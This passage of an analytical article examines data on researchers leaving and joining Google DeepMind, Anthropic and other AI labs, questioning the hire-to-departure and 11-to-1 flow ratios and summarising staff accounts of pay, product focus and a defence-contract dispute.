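These percentages don't show how many people moved, because Nolan's article doesn't give the total number who left. For example, a 25% share would be 25 people if 100 left, and 100 people if 400 left.

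Zeki also calculated how many people each company hired for each one who left. At Google DeepMind, this ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. At Anthropic, it was 22 to 1 in 2025.

A company with a 2:1 ratio of hires to departures is still growing. Suppose a laboratory starts the year with 1,000 researchers, hires 200 and loses 100. It ends the year with 1,100. The ratio can also fall when departures don't rise. If the laboratory loses 50 people every year but cuts its hiring from 600 to 100, its ratio drops from 12:1 to 2:1.

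Both ends of Zeki's comparison may be unreliable. Google merged Brain and DeepMind in the second quarter of 2023, so the starting ratio is too high if Zeki counted Brain staff as arrivals when they changed the employer on their profiles. The final ratio covers at most two-thirds of the last quarter, which was still under way when Zeki compiled its data. The fall is large enough that it probably reflects a real decline, but its exact size is uncertain.

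Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown by about 27% a year since 2022, according to Zeki, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Over three years, those rates would double Google DeepMind's staff and multiply Anthropic's by sixteen, though Anthropic started from a much smaller base.

Google DeepMind's share of all research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, its home region, fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. This was the steepest drop Zeki found for any major AI laboratory in any region. Anthropic and the French company Mistral gained the most. The drop doesn't establish that Google DeepMind hired fewer people there than before, since a share of hiring can shrink just because competitors arrive.

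### Which specialists left

Specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of the people who left Google DeepMind over the year and 15.6% of those who joined. The laboratory may well have ended up with more of these specialists, although Nolan's article describes the change as a net loss. If it hired two people for each one who left, for example, every 100 leavers would include about 19 specialists and the 200 hires about 31. The number of specialists would fall only if the laboratory hired fewer than about 1.2 people for each one who left.

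Zeki also found that 13 of the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left over about five years. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 78% of DeepMind's recruits were still there after two years, and a group of 29 losing people at that rate would also lose about 13 in five years. The comparison is rough, since long-serving staff often leave more slowly than recent recruits. The loss of Jumper, who led the team, matters more than the total.

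### The 11-to-1 figure

SignalFire's May 2025 report also found that engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. SignalFire invests in AI companies, though its list of notable investments includes neither laboratory. The report advertises Beacon, the data platform SignalFire uses to help the startups it funds with hiring.

The word "likelier" suggests that SignalFire compared each engineer's chances of moving, which would already account for the companies' sizes. But SignalFire doesn't mention adjusting for size in its notes on method, and it acknowledges that DeepMind's larger team explains some of the gap. That makes sense only if it compared the raw numbers of moves.

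A difference in size alone can produce a ratio like this. If one laboratory had 5,500 staff and another had 500, and 2% of each moved to the other in a year, the larger would lose 110 people to the smaller and gain 10. The flow would be 11 to 1, even though the two were equally attractive to each other's staff.

The actual difference in size was about that large for part of the period. The Information's *Google DeepMind* (2025) reported that the laboratory had about 5,600 employees in March 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Pasricha's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023 and more than 2,000 by November 2025. Google DeepMind was therefore somewhere between 8 and 19 times as large as Anthropic at the end of 2023. SignalFire's analysis of AI laboratories covered 2023 and 2024, so the difference in size could account for much, and possibly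 all, of the 11-to-1 ratio.

Anthropic is now a large company, so the same ratio would be much harder to explain that way today, but nobody knows whether it still holds. SignalFire (2026) gave no new figure for moves between laboratories in its next annual report.

Retention rates are a fairer comparison because they don't depend directly on company size, and Anthropic's and DeepMind's were almost equal. Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for two years and DeepMind kept 78%, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These figures come from LinkedIn profiles and predate the departures of 2026.

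SignalFire and Zeki also disagree widely about how fast Anthropic replaces staff who leave. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (August 2025) reported that Anthropic was adding engineers two to three times as fast as it lost them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives the exact ratios.

| Company | Hires per departure, Zeki | Hires per departure, SignalFire (August 2025) |
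|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 2.18 |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 2.07 |
| Google | About 2 (Google DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 (whole company) |

The order is the same in both columns, but Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is about eight times SignalFire's. This may be partly because SignalFire counted engineers, while Zeki also counted researchers.

Anthropic's growth fits Zeki's ratio of 22 hires per departure better than SignalFire's 2.68. The company added at least 1,700 people between December 2023 and November 2025. At SignalFire's ratio, about 1,000 people would have left in that time, or a third of everyone who had worked there, which is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own finding that 80% of recruits stay for two years. At Zeki's ratio, only about 80 would have left.

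### What staff told Fortune

Workforce data can't explain why people leave, so Fortune asked staff, who spoke anonymously. Nolan interviewed three current Google DeepMind employees and one former employee for an article published on 10 August 2026. The article of 27 August drew on three current and two former employees. Some people may have been interviewed for both articles, so the total is between five and nine. Most still worked at Google DeepMind and were describing their colleagues' motives, which they may have misjudged.

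Staff talked a great deal about money. Meta and Microsoft were offering large amounts of cash, while Anthropic and OpenAI could offer shares before their initial public offerings (IPOs). One employee described people as "just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google has responded with stock awards that researchers come to own sooner than usual. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that money was Jumper's main reason for leaving.

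Staff were also frustrated at falling behind. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, which three engineers blamed on the company's failure to prioritize coding. One of them, who had long been working 60-hour weeks, said people were burning out. Morale had fallen, and some employees complained that they rarely saw Hassabis, while Google co-founder Sergey Brin was closely involved in the work.

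This frustration dates from a period when Google's models trailed their competitors. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the same index where Google's models had trailed in August. Zeki's data end before October, so they don't show whether departures have slowed since.

Current and former employees also told Kahn that Google was bureaucratic and risk-averse. Alphabet's defenders reply that a profitable company with billions of users can't take the same risks as a startup. SignalFire found in its 2026 report that the leading AI laboratories were starting to be organised like big technology companies, so Anthropic may lose some of this advantage as it grows.

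Another complaint was that Google DeepMind had turned from open-ended research to improving and selling Gemini. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the lab's hiring and retention had worsened as it tightened its publication rules. Carlini had also complained about those rules.

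The turn to products explains why people left to start research companies better than it explains why others chose Anthropic, which also makes its money from language models. It is also hard to reconcile with Zeki's data on specialists. Google DeepMind was gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, while language-model specialists, who had the most to do on Gemini, were leaving in disproportionate numbers. Competition for their skills seems a likelier cause of their departures.

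In the 10 August article, a Google spokesperson said that people regularly move between technology companies and that Hassabis was often in the London office. The spokesperson also acknowledged that Google needed to improve at coding. Google DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on Zeki's findings.

### The dispute over defence contracts

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior Google DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google had already angered many engineers in February 2025 by removing a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

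In May, a group of London staff began a campaign for union recognition. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service.

Nolan's sources didn't list the dispute among the general causes of the departures, but it led to at least one. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June and said the Pentagon deal was the trigger. Nolan doesn't say where Turner went next.

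The dispute could plausibly lead people to join Anthropic in particular, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, whereas Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products. But the deal can't explain why Carlini, Douglas, Schrittwieser and Kingma moved, since they all left more than a year before it.

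### Yao Shunyu's move in the other direction

Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, partly because of Anthropic's politics. He was a theoretical physicist who had moved into AI because he thought physics had too few new experiments and too few opportunities for young people. He joined Anthropic on 1 October 2024, the day Kingma announced his own move there. Yao's professional profile lists work on large-scale reinforcement learning for Claude, including training Claude 3.7 to write code and use software tools.

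In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to leave to strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He believed that most people at Anthropic would also disagree with the description, but he didn't see a way to stay. He said the other 60% was more complicated and mostly involved internal information he couldn't disclose.

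He also wanted to work at a second laboratory. His only job in AI had been at Anthropic, and he didn't want everything he knew to be shaped by one company's methods. He said this mattered more now because researchers working on the core models no longer write papers, so outsiders can't learn a company's methods by reading.

Yao resigned on 19 September 2025 and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. Non-compete clauses have made some researchers moving the other way wait much longer. Despite leaving, he recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to start a career in AI. Tech Buzz China (2026) still listed him at Google DeepMind in June 2026.
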